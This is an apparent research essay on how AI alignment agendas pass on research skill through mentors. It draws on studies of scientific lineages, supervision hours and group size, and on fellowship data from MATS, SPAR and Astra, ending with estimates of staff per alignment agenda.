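In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin examined the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists, 185 of which were sudden. They used an algorithm that groups papers by subject to find the subfields where each scientist had worked, then compared these with similar subfields whose leading scientist had survived. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the subfield, but people who had never worked with the scientist published markedly more.

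Many of the newcomers came from other fields. They drew on different earlier research, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the eminent scientists had used their influence over money or journals to keep people out. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a living leader. However, fewer of them entered where the scientist's collaborators were a tight group or controlled access to funding and publication.

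So the end of a strong lineage can be good for a subfield, at least in the life sciences. A close group of mentors and former students may preserve its judgment well but also discourage people with better ideas. This is a reason to doubt that an agenda needs an unbroken chain of successors. However, the study doesn't show whether the newcomers recovered the old group's unwritten skills or managed without them, since either could have led to high citation counts.

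### What carries over to alignment

Raw success rates are an unreliable measure of mentoring. If a well-known alignment mentor's former fellows mostly get good research jobs, that may be due more to the quality of the applicants than to the mentoring. In Ma's study, the apparent advantage fell from a factor of about five to about two after adjustment, and selection could still explain some of what remained. Nobody has made the same comparison in alignment, so selection could be stronger or weaker there.

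Waldinger's results give the best reason to think that senior people have a real effect on newcomers. But the students he studied worked on their theses for about three years, whereas a fellowship project may last three months. Scaling the 13-point effect on publishing a dissertation down to three months would give about one point, but we can't work out the effect of a fellowship this way because the benefit probably doesn't build up evenly over time. The Glasgow physicists learned the details they needed for sapphire in a few weeks of joint work, while learning to choose good research problems may take several projects.

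The measures of success are also a problem. Prizes, citations and professorships reward work that other academics value, but an alignment agenda can produce popular papers while doing little to reduce risk. A mentor could also teach fellows to write well and choose fashionable problems, which would help their careers without improving their judgment about alignment. Liénard's outcome, whether students go on to train others, is more useful for studying lineages, but it would need to count only those who train others on the same agenda.

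The findings about outsiders may apply least well to small agendas. American medical schools and academic medical centres employed over 200,000 faculty members in 2015, so a vacant subfield had many researchers close enough to move in. A very small agenda, such as the learning-theoretic one, may have nobody in that position. Azoulay and colleagues caution against applying their results to fields with different structures, such as pure mathematics, where teams are very small. Interpretability is more like the subfields they studied, because many machine-learning researchers already have relevant skills.

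A fellowship could test the effect of mentors by assigning some fellows at random. Ma and colleagues rule this out for PhD students because it could harm the students' careers, but the stakes are lower in a three-month project. When two mentors would be happy to take the same fellows, and the fellows would be happy with either mentor, the programme could assign them by coin flip. Researchers who didn't know the assignments could later judge the fellows' project proposals, and employment records would show who stayed on their mentor's agenda.

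The test would need a large sample. If 19% of one group and 29% of the other reached some later milestone, a difference as large as Waldinger's effect on becoming a professor, the test would need roughly 280 fellows in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. A programme would probably have to pool several years of fellows and many pairs of mentors. Ratings of proposals would need fewer people, because a score carries more information than a yes or no, but only if the judges can recognize good alignment research.

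## How many students can one mentor train well?

Nobody has found a fixed limit. In chemistry, neuroscience and physics, students who share a mentor with many others are less likely to train anyone themselves. But those who do train others tend to have more students and citations than their counterparts from small groups.

The main reason to expect a limit is that mentors have little time. A mentor with six hours a week for supervision can give three students two hours each, or ten students 36 minutes each. But a student who gets 36 minutes also has nine other students to learn from, so a larger group isn't necessarily a worse place to train.

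### Students from big and small groups

Xing, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups*, used the Academic Family Tree, a website where volunteers record who trained whom. They linked it to a database of publications, which gave them 309,654 scientists and over nine million papers. Their results depend on two definitions:

- Group size is the number of people the same mentor trained within five years either side of a student's graduation, including the student. It covers postdocs as well as PhD students. If each person stays for five years, a group of ten means about five people at any one time.
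- Survival means training at least one student within 25 years of graduating. To leave room for those 25 years, Xing and colleagues only counted people who graduated by 1995.

The researchers compared students whose groups were in the top quarter by size for their graduation year (big groups) with those whose groups were in the bottom quarter (small groups). In the 1990s, survival in academia was 30% to 40% lower for students from big groups, though the gap varied by field and year. In physics in 1990, 61% of students from small groups and 33% of those from big groups survived, according to Physics World's *Early-career researchers in large research groups are more likely to leave academia*, so the rate was 46% lower for big groups.

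A later, peer-reviewed version of the study covers over 1.5 million researchers and finds a gap in the same direction, according to University of Copenhagen's *Larger research groups can hamper academic survival* (2025). Slashdot's *Study Reveals Lab Size Impacts PhD Students' Academic Careers* puts the gap in that version at 38% to 48% from the 1980s to 1995.

Among survivors, the advantage reversed, with those from big groups training more students and receiving more citations a year. Among people who graduated in chemistry and physics between 1990 and 1995, those from small groups were more likely to train a few students, while those from big groups were more likely to train more than five. In neuroscience, small groups kept a slight advantage throughout.

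Big groups might train their survivors better, or they might just lose more of their weaker students, which would raise the average of those who remain. If a third of one group survives and 61% of another, the first group's survivors are probably more select, even if both groups started out equally able and learned the same amount.

### What survival says about a lineage

Like the outcome that Liénard and colleagues used, survival is a closer measure of whether a lineage reproduces itself than prizes or citations are, because a student counts only if they train someone. But a mentor with a low survival rate can still produce many successors by taking more students. At the 1990 rates for physics, a group of three from the "small" category would produce 1.8 new mentors on average, while a group of ten from the "big" category would produce 3.3. A big group produces more new mentors than a small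 one once it is about 1.85 times as large. So a mentor who only wanted to continue the lineage might take ten students, even though each student would have better odds in a group of three. The group sizes here are invented, and the calculation assumes that the survival rate wouldn't change if the same mentor took more people. It also ignores how well the new mentors were prepared.

Survival counts some successful researchers as dropouts, including those who do excellent research in industry and those who publish for decades without formally supervising anyone. Such careers may often be what the student wanted. *Charting the STEM PhD student landscape* (Powell, 2025) reports that 24% of respondents to Nature's 2025 survey of PhD students most wanted to work in industry. Missing these successes would matter a lot in alignment, because a researcher at an AI company can guide junior colleagues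 for years without appearing in any academic genealogy.

Academic survival rates also count students who go on to train people on a different agenda. For an alignment lineage, the relevant figure is the replacement number (R), the average number of a mentor's students who become mentors in the same lineage. An estimate of R based on academic survival rates could be too high if many students change agenda, or too low if many mentor outside universities.

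### Do students from big groups get too little attention?

Xing and colleagues think so, and they have some indirect evidence. When they matched students on factors such as early publications and their mentor's record, those in big groups were still less likely to survive. Students also survived less often when their mentor published more papers a year, perhaps because those mentors were busier. In big groups, survivors had written more papers with their mentor than dropouts had. Small groups showed no clear difference, which might mean that their mentors divided their attention more evenly.

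None of this measures attention directly. A mentor with many students may choose to write papers with the most promising ones, who would have survived anyway.

Some other explanations have little to do with mentoring. Donna Ginther, an economist at the University of Kansas, and her colleagues found that PhD graduates have worse academic job prospects in disciplines with larger teams, according to CORDIS's *How important is teamwork for academic success*. If a field trains far more people than it has permanent jobs for, many will leave no matter how good their mentors were.

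Missing records could also produce a false gap. If a mentor trained ten people but volunteers entered only the three who became professors, the mentor would appear to have a small group with a 100% survival rate. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that missing records could distort group size, but argue that their matching reduces the problem.

Woo and Shibayama (2026), in *Reproduction of Scientists*, avoided much of this problem by using American dissertation records, which include students regardless of what they do later. They studied 17,010 mentors and 78,102 students, although they could only follow students who had published. Students whose mentors supervised more PhDs over their careers were more likely to stop publishing, and published less while they continued. Woo and Shibayama suggest that these mentors may spread their effort more thinly, and that students of the same mentor may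 compete for the same jobs. Competition for jobs could contribute to these results even if the students were trained well.

### Mentors early and late in their careers

If attention matters, a mentor's students might do worse as the mentor gets busier. *The role of mentorship on protégé performance* (Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral, 2010) reports a pattern like this among 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960. The study looked at fecundity, the number of students a researcher goes on to train.

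To work out what to expect by chance, they made 1,000 random versions of the family tree. Each version kept everyone's graduation year and number of students, but shuffled who had trained whom. Compared with these random trees:

- Students of mentors who trained fewer than three people had 37% more students of their own than expected.
- Students of mentors who trained ten or more had 29% more than expected if they graduated in the first third of the mentor's career.
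- Students of the same prolific mentors had 31% fewer than expected if they graduated in the last third.

If students simply copied their mentors, people with unprolific mentors would train few students themselves, so the first result is surprising. Malmgren and colleagues suggest that unprolific mentors may have put more effort into each student, or attracted students more suited to mentoring. Prolific mentors may have put less effort into each student as they got older, or ambitious students may have preferred younger prolific mentors. The data can't separate these explanations.

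The results are also weak evidence about crowding. A mathematician who trains 12 people over 40 years, for five years each, has only one or two students at a time on average. Differences between the start and end of a prolific career might reflect changes in the mentor's other duties, or in how close they were to current research.

Malmgren and colleagues also found that opportunity matters. The number of students each mathematician trains fits a mixture of two types of career. In each type, a mentor has a fixed probability ξ of training another student, however many they have already trained, so the chance of finishing with exactly *k* students is (1 − ξ)ξ*ᵏ*. Their estimates imply that ξ is about 0.90 for one type and 0.12 for the other. Mathematicians of the first type train about nine students on average, while about 88% of the second type train none.

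These probabilities were stable for 60 years, but the share of mathematicians with the first type of career varied widely with wars and academic funding. So even well-trained students may not become mentors unless someone pays them to do research and gives them students.

### How much supervision do PhD students get?

A PhD in the United States takes about five or six years, according to Woo and Shibayama. The hours of supervision vary widely, and about half of the PhD students in Nature's 2025 survey spent less than one hour a week with their supervisor.

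| Where students were based | Share with under an hour a week |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 61% |
| Germany | 60% |
| United States | 48% |
| India | 40% |

At the other end, 8% of the American students in Powell's summary got more than three hours a week. The 3,785 respondents chose to take part, as *Nature has a lovely, open-source annual graduate survey* points out, so they may not be typical. But the British figure is close to the 63% in *PhD Life* (2020), from the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI).

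Supervisors report somewhat more. In a 2024 survey of British supervisors, each student typically received about 60 hours a year (just over an hour a week) from a main supervisor and 25 hours a year from a second one, according to Times Higher Education's *PhD supervision ‘undervalued’ by UK universities*. Supervisors may count time spent reading drafts, which students don't see, and a few generous supervisors could raise the average well above what most students get.

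Over a four-year PhD, those figures would add up to 240 hours with the main supervisor and 100 with the second. A three-month fellowship with an hour of mentoring a week would add up to about 13 hours.

In the Japanese national survey that *Impact of Ph.D. training* analyses, 60% of PhD graduates had received instruction at least weekly, and 10% had received it once a quarter or less.

Most American mentors have few students. In Woo and Shibayama's larger sample, mentors had supervised an average of 3.5 PhD students over the years on record, with a median of two. About 5% had supervised more than ten, but they must have trained at least 16% of all the students, so crowding affects a larger share of students than of mentors.

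More supervision seems to make students happier. In Nature's survey, 69% of those who got less than an hour a week were at least moderately satisfied with their PhD, compared with 82% of those who got more. That doesn't show that the students who got more became better researchers, and students who get on well with a supervisor may ask for more meetings.

Universities also give supervisors limited reason to find the extra time. A study of promotion criteria at 70 British universities found that most reward the number of students who finish. Only 10% of the universities that link promotion to PhD supervision mention its quality, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Quantity, not quality’ of PhD supervisions key to promotion*.

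### Who else teaches in a large group?

*Mentoring practices that predict doctoral student outcomes in a biological sciences cohort* (Debray, Dewald-Wang and Ennis, 2024) surveyed 129 PhD students at the University of California, Berkeley. Students who met their adviser more often felt better prepared for academic research and were more likely to be on track to finish on time, though they were no more likely to have submitted a paper as first author. Meeting frequency predicted most outcomes better than lab size did.

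Students in the largest and smallest labs saw their advisers least. Debray and colleagues think that advisers in large labs are short of time, or delegate supervision to postdocs and senior students. They suspect that some labs are small because the adviser puts little effort into mentoring, and so struggles to attract or keep students. The survey covers one university at one time, so these explanations are guesses. They also may not apply to a small alignment agenda, which could have few people because it is new or unpopular, even if its mentor is excellent.

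Delegation can work well. For example, the fellow's probe seemed to detect truth but may only have detected the word "not". An older student who had once made the same mistake could have caught it as easily as the mentor did, and might have been sitting at the next desk. A postdoc may even teach practical details better than the mentor. Collins found that everyone who successfully taught others to build the laser had a working one of their own, and a senior researcher may not have run an experiment for years.

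Group meetings let each student learn from more of the mentor's time. If the mentor with ten students and six hours a week spends two of those hours on a group meeting, each student's individual time falls from 36 minutes to 24. But each student spends two hours watching the mentor react to other people's results. They can guess what the mentor will say about nine other projects and find out immediately whether they were right. They also see people disagree with the mentor, which may help them notice the mentor's blind spots.

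Postdocs and older students are less likely to replace a mentor in choosing problems, since they have finished fewer projects. A postdoc who has worked on two projects can explain why an experiment failed, but may have little idea which of five research directions will still look worthwhile in three years. If students in a large group learn technique from the postdocs and rarely see the mentor, they might become good experimenters with weak judgment about what to work on. The surveys and genealogies don't measure whether this happens.

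Genealogies also leave out most of the help students get from people other than their official mentor. Xing and colleagues note that postdocs, teachers and other staff mentor students informally, and that their data contain only formal relationships. In the Japanese survey, 35% of PhD graduates had received instruction at least monthly from another faculty member at their university, and 21% had received some from researchers who weren't faculty. Team supervision is becoming more common in Britain, according to the *UK Research Supervision Survey 2024 Report* (Gower, Clegg and Cleaver, 2024). How many students one mentor can train therefore depends partly on how much of the training the mentor does.

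NERDS, the research group of Roberta Sinatra, one of Xing's co-authors, tries to get the benefits of both large and small groups. It describes itself as fairly big but with several mentors, none of whom is too busy (NERDS, 2025). That sounds sensible, but the group's own description is weak evidence that the arrangement works.

### A lone mentor in a small agenda

Suppose an agenda has one mentor, who takes two fellows for three months. Each fellow gets a lot of the mentor's time by academic standards, perhaps several hours a week. But if the mentor is away for two weeks, the fellows can only ask each other, and they both arrived on the same day. They have no postdoc to warn them that the measuring tool often gives misleading readings. Unless former fellows stayed on, they have no older students to ask either, so the mentor has to explain the same basics to each new pair.

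A group meeting of three people also gives each fellow only one other project to learn from. If the mentor has a bad habit, such as dropping ideas too early, neither fellow has the experience to object.

People in the same office who work on neighbouring agendas can help teach the more general parts of research taste, but the only mentor in agent foundations may still have to teach most of the specialized knowledge.

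Students may have less freedom to explore when their mentor has few students. Woo and Shibayama found that students of these mentors published more and kept publishing for longer if their dissertations stayed close to the mentor's work. Staying close made less difference when the mentor had many students. But in fast-changing fields, students who moved further from their mentor's topics tended to have longer careers. AI is changing quickly, so it's unclear which pattern would apply to a small alignment agenda.

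Mentorship can therefore be thin in two ways. A mentor can have too many students to give each enough attention, which I will call crowding, or too few experienced people around, which I will call isolation.

 

An agenda can have both problems, for instance if a lone mentor takes eight fellows. Counting students per mentor would show the crowding, but detecting the isolation would also require counting the postdocs, former fellows and other mentors on the agenda.

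Taking fewer students relieves crowding, but it can make isolation worse. A lone mentor who takes one fellow instead of three has more time for that fellow but fewer people who might stay and help train the next ones. A second experienced researcher would help with both problems, if one is available.

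## How much mentoring do new alignment researchers get, and what limits it?

New alignment researchers who join a fellowship usually get an hour or two a week with a mentor, for three to five months. Far more researchers volunteer to mentor than the best-known programme can take, so a shortage of willing mentors doesn't seem to explain why fellows get so little time. The shortage looks more serious in the jobs that follow, where someone senior has to supervise a junior colleague for years.

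### What the fellowships offer

MATS planned its summer 2026 cohort, its largest so far, for 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Fellows work full-time on a research project for 10 to 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley, and should expect at least one hour a week with their mentor, plus messages in between. Each fellow joins a stream, in which one or more mentors and their fellows work on a shared agenda. Fellows can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and about 80% of those who applied in recent cohorts got one.

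MATS says it is expanding to three fellowships a year. Its first autumn cohort runs for ten weeks, from September 28 to December 4, 2026, and a 12-week winter cohort starts on January 19, 2027.

Fellows often share a mentor, even with 100 mentors for 120 fellows, because some mentors share a project while others take several fellows. In the winter 2024-25 cohort, the median fellow shared a mentor with two others. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, has worked with about 60 fellows over the years, close to a tenth of the 631 alumni MATS counts.

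The weekly hour is a minimum, and streams use their time differently:

- An agent foundations stream offers each fellow an hour alone with the mentor every week, plus a two-hour group meeting.
- Fellows at the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit that works on theory, meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and often for two or three. They also spend about a quarter of their time working with other researchers or learning about their work.
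- A control stream has an hour a week for going through the fellow's research log. The mentor encourages daily written updates and usually answers questions within two days.
- Arthur Conmy, who leads a stream on interpretability techniques, schedules one hour a week for the whole group and often arranges extra meetings.

The AI company Anthropic has taken more than 200 people on four-month fellowships since early 2025. Astra, a five-month fellowship in Berkeley, includes a weekly meeting with a senior expert and another with a research manager, according to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*. SPAR is part-time and remote, so it can take more people. Its organizer, Kairos, counted 309 participants on 80 projects in autumn 2025.

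| Programme | Length | Contact with a mentor, as advertised | Where projects come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 10–12 weeks, then up to 12 months | At least one hour a week | Varies, but mentors often propose or shape them |
| Anthropic Fellows | Four months | "Close mentorship", with no number of hours | Mentors pitch ideas |
| Astra (empirical stream) | Five months | One meeting a week | Host organizations pitch ideas |
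| SPAR | Three months, sometimes longer | Mentors give 2–10 hours a week to the project | Mentors offer projects |

SPAR's figure is the mentor's total commitment, so each participant may get much less. In autumn 2025, projects averaged about four participants. If each project had one mentor, two hours of mentoring a week came to about half an hour per participant, and ten hours came to about two and a half. Participants who met the mentor as a group got more time but had to share it.

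SPAR also draws on less experienced mentors, which helps explain how it could offer more than 130 projects in spring 2026. SPAR says it typically looks for people with as much research experience as a late-stage PhD student or a MATS fellow. Some MATS fellows have years of research behind them, but others may have finished only one short alignment project, and would have found out only once whether a problem they worked on was a good choice.

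### Who chooses the problem?

In all four programmes, mentors play a large part in choosing problems. In one MATS stream, on cybersecurity benchmarks, mentors assign the direction and fellows decide how to pursue it. In another, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and other organizations pitch projects at the start, and fellows have about a week to try some before stating their preferences.

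This is sensible, since a newcomer would probably pick a worse problem and has only 12 weeks to work on it. But it gives fellows uneven practice at the parts of research taste. They might design experiments and interpret results every week but choose a problem once or not at all.

A mentor who keeps steering can also hide how much the fellow has learned. Conmy tells applicants that he finds it somewhat easier to steer a project than to teach someone to work fast from scratch. Suppose a mentor tells a fellow to drop a weak experiment in week four and to follow up an odd result in week seven. The resulting paper may be excellent, but an employer can't tell from it whether the fellow would have made either decision alone. This could be one reason organizations told MATS Research that three-month projects often reveal too little about independence.

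A fellow could still practise on the pitches, much as in one of Olah's exercises, by ranking ten proposed projects before anyone starts and looking at the list again a year later. They would have to find out what happened to projects that nobody published.

MATS reports that fellows who took part in the extension in 2024 valued the extra autonomy and the time to finish experiments and write them up. They described the main programme as a time to learn their way around the field and begin a project. So the steering may be only an early stage for many fellows, but those who leave after 12 weeks may miss the more independent stage that follows.

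### How many hours does that add up to?

Contact hours are the scheduled time a fellow or student spends with a mentor. The totals below are simple multiplication and depend heavily on the weekly figure.

| Training | Assumed contact | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10-week fellowship | 1 hour a week | 10 |
| 12-week fellowship | 1 hour a week | 12 |
| 12-week fellowship | 2 hours a week | 24 |
| 12-week fellowship and 48-week extension | 1 hour a week throughout | 60 |
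| 12-week fellowship and 48-week extension | 2 hours a week, then half an hour | 48 |
| Five-year PhD | 1 hour a week, 45 weeks a year | 225 |

In winter 2023-24, fellows in the main programme reported that their mentors spent a median of two hours a week communicating with them, according to Rocket and colleagues. The mean was three hours, so some fellows got much more than the rest. These figures may include messages, which don't count as contact hours in the table.

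An hour a week is also roughly what PhD students get, and many get less. Fellowships therefore compare well with PhDs in weekly mentoring, but they are much shorter. At one hour a week, a fellow on a 12-week program gets about a twentieth of the mentoring a PhD student gets in total. A 48-week extension raises that to about a quarter.

Even a quarter may be too high, because mentors usually meet fellows less often during the extension. According to MATS (2026), about 75% of fellows continue into the extension, which takes up about 60% of all the time fellows spend in the programme. In 2024, fellows found research managers more helpful in the extension than in the main programme, largely because mentors were less involved and fellows had to work more independently.

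The extra years of a PhD also give students time to see how their choices turn out. A student who picks a problem in the first year may know by the third whether it was worth picking, and can discuss with their supervisor what they misjudged. A fellow might have 12 useful meetings about a project but leave before anyone knows whether it mattered.

#### What the hours leave out

Contact hours don't measure most of what a fellow might learn informally. A mentor who replies to a written update every day could easily give as much feedback in messages as in the weekly meeting. Fellows also share offices, meals and housing with people working on other agendas, and they might learn more about a failed experiment from someone at lunch than from their mentor. Most also meet a research manager every week.

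The hours also don't measure what happens in a meeting. One fellow in winter 2023-24 worked remotely and, in the last few weeks, met their mentor once a week for 20 to 30 minutes. The fellow spent most of that time reporting progress, and did the project mostly alone, with help from others. Another fellow thought their mentor wasn't involved enough, but found another fellow, a research manager and others in the cohort more helpful, and got enough guidance from them. Much of what these two fellows learned probably didn't come from their mentors.

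Informal help is less likely to cover knowledge specific to a small agenda, and a remote fellow working on one might have only their mentor to ask.

#### How extensions add to a mentor's load

Longer training for fellows also means more work for mentors. If a mentor takes two fellows in each of the three yearly cohorts and three quarters of them stay for an extension, that makes 4.5 extensions a year. The mentor would then have two or three extension fellows at any one time if extensions last six months, and four or five if they last a year.

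During a main programme, the mentor would therefore supervise four to seven people, even though they took only two new ones. At an hour each, this would take four to seven hours a week. A mentor who takes part in one cohort a year would have a third as many extension fellows. Moving to three cohorts a year lets the programme train more people, but it will need mentors who can supervise overlapping groups, or different mentors for each cohort.

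### What do fellows gain?

In winter 2023-24, fellows rated their own gains on scales of 0 to 10. They reported average gains of 1.35 points for research taste, 1.53 for depth of technical skills and 1.93 for breadth of knowledge. This order is plausible, since people can broaden their knowledge through talks and reading but get feedback on their taste more slowly.

The ratings are a poor measure of how much anyone's taste improved. Someone with bad judgment about research may also be bad at assessing their own judgment. Fellows who have just spent three months on a programme may want to believe it was worthwhile, which would push their ratings up. But a good mentor might show a fellow how much they had been missing, and the fellow would then rate themselves lower than before despite having improved.

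Mentorship was the most valuable part of the programme for 38% of the 61 fellows who answered. Fifteen didn't choose any part, so mentorship was the choice of about half of those who did. The others chose things like the office or the people they met. Some of those benefits depend on mentors too, since fellows may have met their new contacts through a mentor.

Mentors thought that 77% of the 56 fellows they evaluated could write a first-author paper for a top conference, and that 41% could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team. These ratings are more useful than self-ratings because mentors can compare fellows with other researchers. But the mentors had chosen these fellows and spent months training them, so they may have been generous.

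MATS followed up some of the same cohort. Of the 36 fellows who went on to the 2024 extension, about 75% published their work in some form, including blog posts and code. Eighteen people answered questions about five months after the extension ended:

- Eleven were working full-time on AI safety.
- Six were doing independent research, so they may have had no senior colleague at all.
- Three had no work.

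Some people fit more than one of these descriptions. MATS found no clear case of a fellow who had planned to join a leading AI company and did so, although one had joined in a role outside safety. The mentors may have been too optimistic about job offers, but they were judging fellows' ability, and there may have been too few jobs for capable people. Eighteen answers are too few to say much about which explanation is right.

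More recent figures cover more people in less detail. MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Over 35% of Anthropic's past fellows joined the company full-time to work on AI safety. Over 80% of Astra's first cohort have full-time jobs in AI safety, according to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*.

It is hard to know how many of these people would have entered the field anyway. In winter 2023-24, 24% of MATS fellows said they might otherwise have done independent alignment research without a mentor, and 13% said they might have done it with one. Many others expected to study or to work at an ordinary technology company. So the programme probably brought some people into the field and gave mentors to many who would not have had one. But these are fellows' guesses about what they would have done, and nobody followed a similar group of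 rejected applicants to check.

These figures don't measure how many people stayed on their mentor's agenda or went on to train others. About 10% of MATS alumni have founded organizations or research teams in AI safety, some of which may be pursuing new agendas.

Aryan Bhatt's career shows how a mentor's lineage can continue. He was an Astra fellow under Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, and says that Shlegeris taught him a lot about doing good research. Bhatt then joined Redwood, where he runs a team, and both men are listed as Astra mentors. If he trains people on the same agenda, he would count towards Shlegeris's replacement number. But Constellation chose his story to advertise the fellowship, and one case can't show how common such careers are.

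MATS could get better evidence about research taste without much extra work. Applicants to empirical research, its largest area, may already take a test of it before they choose streams. MATS could give a new version at the end of the programme to fellows and to applicants who narrowly missed a place, then compare how much each group had improved. A difference would reflect the whole programme, not just the mentors. The test would also have to cover general judgment, so it might miss judgment specific to each agenda.

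### Is there a shortage of mentors?

Rocket and colleagues report that the programme believes mentor time is its "limiting constraint". The organizations that MATS Research interviewed in late 2025 also named a shortage of supervisors as a major bottleneck, even where they had money to hire.

The interviews also suggest that a fellow without a mentor misses out on a credible reference as well as training. Employers with few supervisors can't take on someone who needs a lot of help, so they rely heavily on references from people they trust. They give academic references much less weight, since "every professor says their students are brilliant", but a known safety researcher who has worked with a candidate can say how the candidate handles setbacks.

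MATS Research suggests that mentors fill in a standard evaluation of each fellow's taste, speed, communication and independence. This would make each mentor's judgment more useful to employers without requiring many more hours. Some employers also asked for four-week trials, which could screen four or five times as many people. These trials would be a good way to find people who already have judgment, but each fellow would have only about four weekly meetings, which is too few to pass much of it on.

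For the winter 2024-25 cohort, 87 researchers applied to MATS as mentors and asked for a total of 223 fellows, but MATS expected to take 80. Even if every mentor asked for slightly more fellows than they could supervise, the programme had offers of supervision for far more people than it could support.

Money was a limit in the previous winter too. MATS couldn't admit as many fellows as its mentors wanted, so it divided the places among the mentors. It had cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, which made room for about 18 more fellows. The cut couldn't have done that if mentors had been the only bottleneck.

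The number of mentors has also grown faster than the number of fellows. MATS had 63 fellows and just over 20 mentors in winter 2023-24, and planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026. Not all of this growth helps alignment, because the programme now has mentors in areas such as biosecurity, policy and founding organizations. Some mentors may also give only a little time to a project that someone else leads. But the number of mentors probably couldn't have grown this much if the field had a severe shortage of people willing to mentor.

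#### Willing mentors and highly rated mentors

Considering mentor quality resolves some of the disagreement. MATS asked 12advisers with AI safety experience to rate 87 mentor applicants. As a rule of thumb, it accepted those who averaged at least 7 out of 10, and took some of those between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied. There can therefore be many willing mentors but too few excellent ones.

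But MATS chose these cut-offs partly to fit the number of places. The applicants asked for about 2.6 fellows each, so around 31 mentors with average requests would have filled all 80 places. MATS would have had to turn away more than half of the applicants even if all of them had been excellent, so we can't infer from the rejections how many would have been poor mentors.

The advisers were also judging more than the ability to teach, so a high rating can mean that an adviser likes someone's agenda or research. Some excellent researchers are bad at explaining their decisions, while people with an unpopular agenda may train others very well. Advisers who mostly work on a few popular agendas might underrate mentors from small ones, which is one reason MATS made room for applicants with lower scores.

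A useful test would compare fellows whose mentors scored just above 7 with fellows whose mentors scored just below it. If their later work were equally good, MATS could take more mentors without harming quality, and funding would be the main limit. If fellows with lower-rated mentors did much worse, the programme would be right that good mentor time is scarce. The comparison would also need to account for how good the fellows were at the start, because stronger applicants may prefer highly rated mentors.

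MATS also considers mentors' experience when it allocates fellows. Rocket and colleagues explain that an experienced mentor might get four fellows before a less experienced one gets any. But at some point, giving a new mentor a first fellow is worth more than giving an experienced mentor an eighth. The new mentor also learns to mentor, and so may be able to take more fellows in later years.

#### Places on a programme and jobs with supervision

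Taking a fellow is a much smaller commitment than hiring someone. The programme pays the fellow's stipend and provides an office and a research manager, and the mentor can stop after 12 weeks. An employer has to pay a salary and find someone to supervise the new person for as long as they stay. A researcher might therefore be willing to mentor two fellows a year but be unable to take on another junior employee.

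Suppose an organization has five senior researchers, who each supervise three juniors. If juniors stay for three years, five of these 15 jobs open up each year. Now suppose each senior researcher also mentors two fellows a year. Ten fellows finish each year, but the organization can hire at most five of them. Although every fellow had a mentor, there is still a shortage of supervision for those who want to continue.

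These numbers are invented, and a real fellow could find a job elsewhere. Juniors may also learn to supervise others before they leave, which would create more room. But the example shows how there can be more would-be mentors than places for them while employers complain of too few supervisors. More funding for fellowships would let MATS use more of the mentors who apply, but it would also send more people to compete for the same jobs.

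Supervised jobs probably matter more than fellowships for passing on judgment within an agenda, since learning to choose good problems may take several projects. A fellow who moves into a supervised job can keep learning from someone more experienced. If they do independent research instead, they may have to guess which of their habits are good.

However, headcount limits rather than supervision constrain hiring at some larger organizations. Fellows from other countries may also need a visa. An agenda could therefore lose a promising successor even if it had a mentor, enough money and plenty of time for training.

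### What does mentoring cost the mentor?

In the winter 2023-24 survey, 95% of mentors said that mentoring one more fellow would take time from their own projects. For 74%, mentoring took time from the same projects they pursued outside MATS. Mentors still rated their likelihood of recommending MATS to other researchers at 8.2 out of 10 on average.

Mentors also spend time choosing fellows. In the same cohort, some mentors accepted as few as 2.6% of the people who applied to them. At that rate, a mentor who wants two fellows has to consider about 77 applicants. If the mentor spends 20 minutes on each, that takes about 26 hours, slightly more than the 24 hours needed to meet each fellow for an hour a week over 12 weeks. MATS now runs central tests before mentors see most applications, which should remove some of this work, but mentors still often interview applicants or set them tasks.

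Mentors commonly said that mentoring advanced their own projects and gave them experience of supervising others. Suppose a mentor spends two hours a week with each of two fellows, and an average of two more hours a week on choosing them. The mentor gives up six hours a week and gets 80 hours of the fellows' work. If all of that work goes into the mentor's project, the project gains as long as an hour of a fellow's time is worth at least five minutes of the mentor's. That may be why so many busy researchers apply to be mentors.

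Short fellowships are probably a worse use of mentors' time in small theoretical agendas. A fellow who can program could be running useful interpretability experiments in the first week. The agent foundations stream is meant for people who are good at both philosophy and mathematics, and settling on a topic is expected to take up to two weeks. A fellow might then need much of the remaining time to learn which approaches have already failed. A lone mentor may give up a good part of the agenda's research time for very little if the fellow leaves after 12 weeks, though the same early hours could be very well spent if the fellow stays for a year.

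## How many senior researchers does each alignment agenda have?

The largest alignment agendas probably have a dozen or more people who could train newcomers, while many of the smallest have one or two. Nobody has counted senior researchers by agenda, so these are rough estimates from staff numbers and lists of mentors.

### Staff on each agenda

Arb Research divides technical AI safety into 74 entries at its most detailed level and estimates the number of staff for 63 of them. Most estimates are ranges, so the table sorts the entries by the top of the range.

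| Highest estimate of staff (FTE) | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 18 | Learning-theoretic agenda (3), human inductive biases (4), brain-like AGI safety (1–5) |
| 11–30 | 12 | Defences against poisoned training data (5–20), comparing models before and after fine-tuning (10–30) |
| 31–60 | 19 | Control (5–50), pragmatic interpretability (30–60) |
| 61–100 | 9 | Sparse autoencoders and related methods (50–100), monitoring a model's written reasoning (10–100) |
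| Over 100, or "100+" | 5 | Reverse-engineering models (100–200), capability tests (100+) |
| No estimate | 11 | Agent foundations, debate |

Two of the smallest agendas are based on studying people. Researchers on human inductive biases study how people learn things like trust and honesty, in case future AI systems could learn them the same way. Researchers on brain-like AGI safety try to work out which brain circuits produce social instincts and to adapt some of them for AI. The table leaves out the 500 or more people who adjust models through further training, because Arb gives only one figure for that whole family of methods.

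Many of the ranges are very wide. At least 18 of the 63 agendas listed have ten people or fewer, even if every true figure is at the top of its range, and as many as 42 do if every figure is at the bottom.

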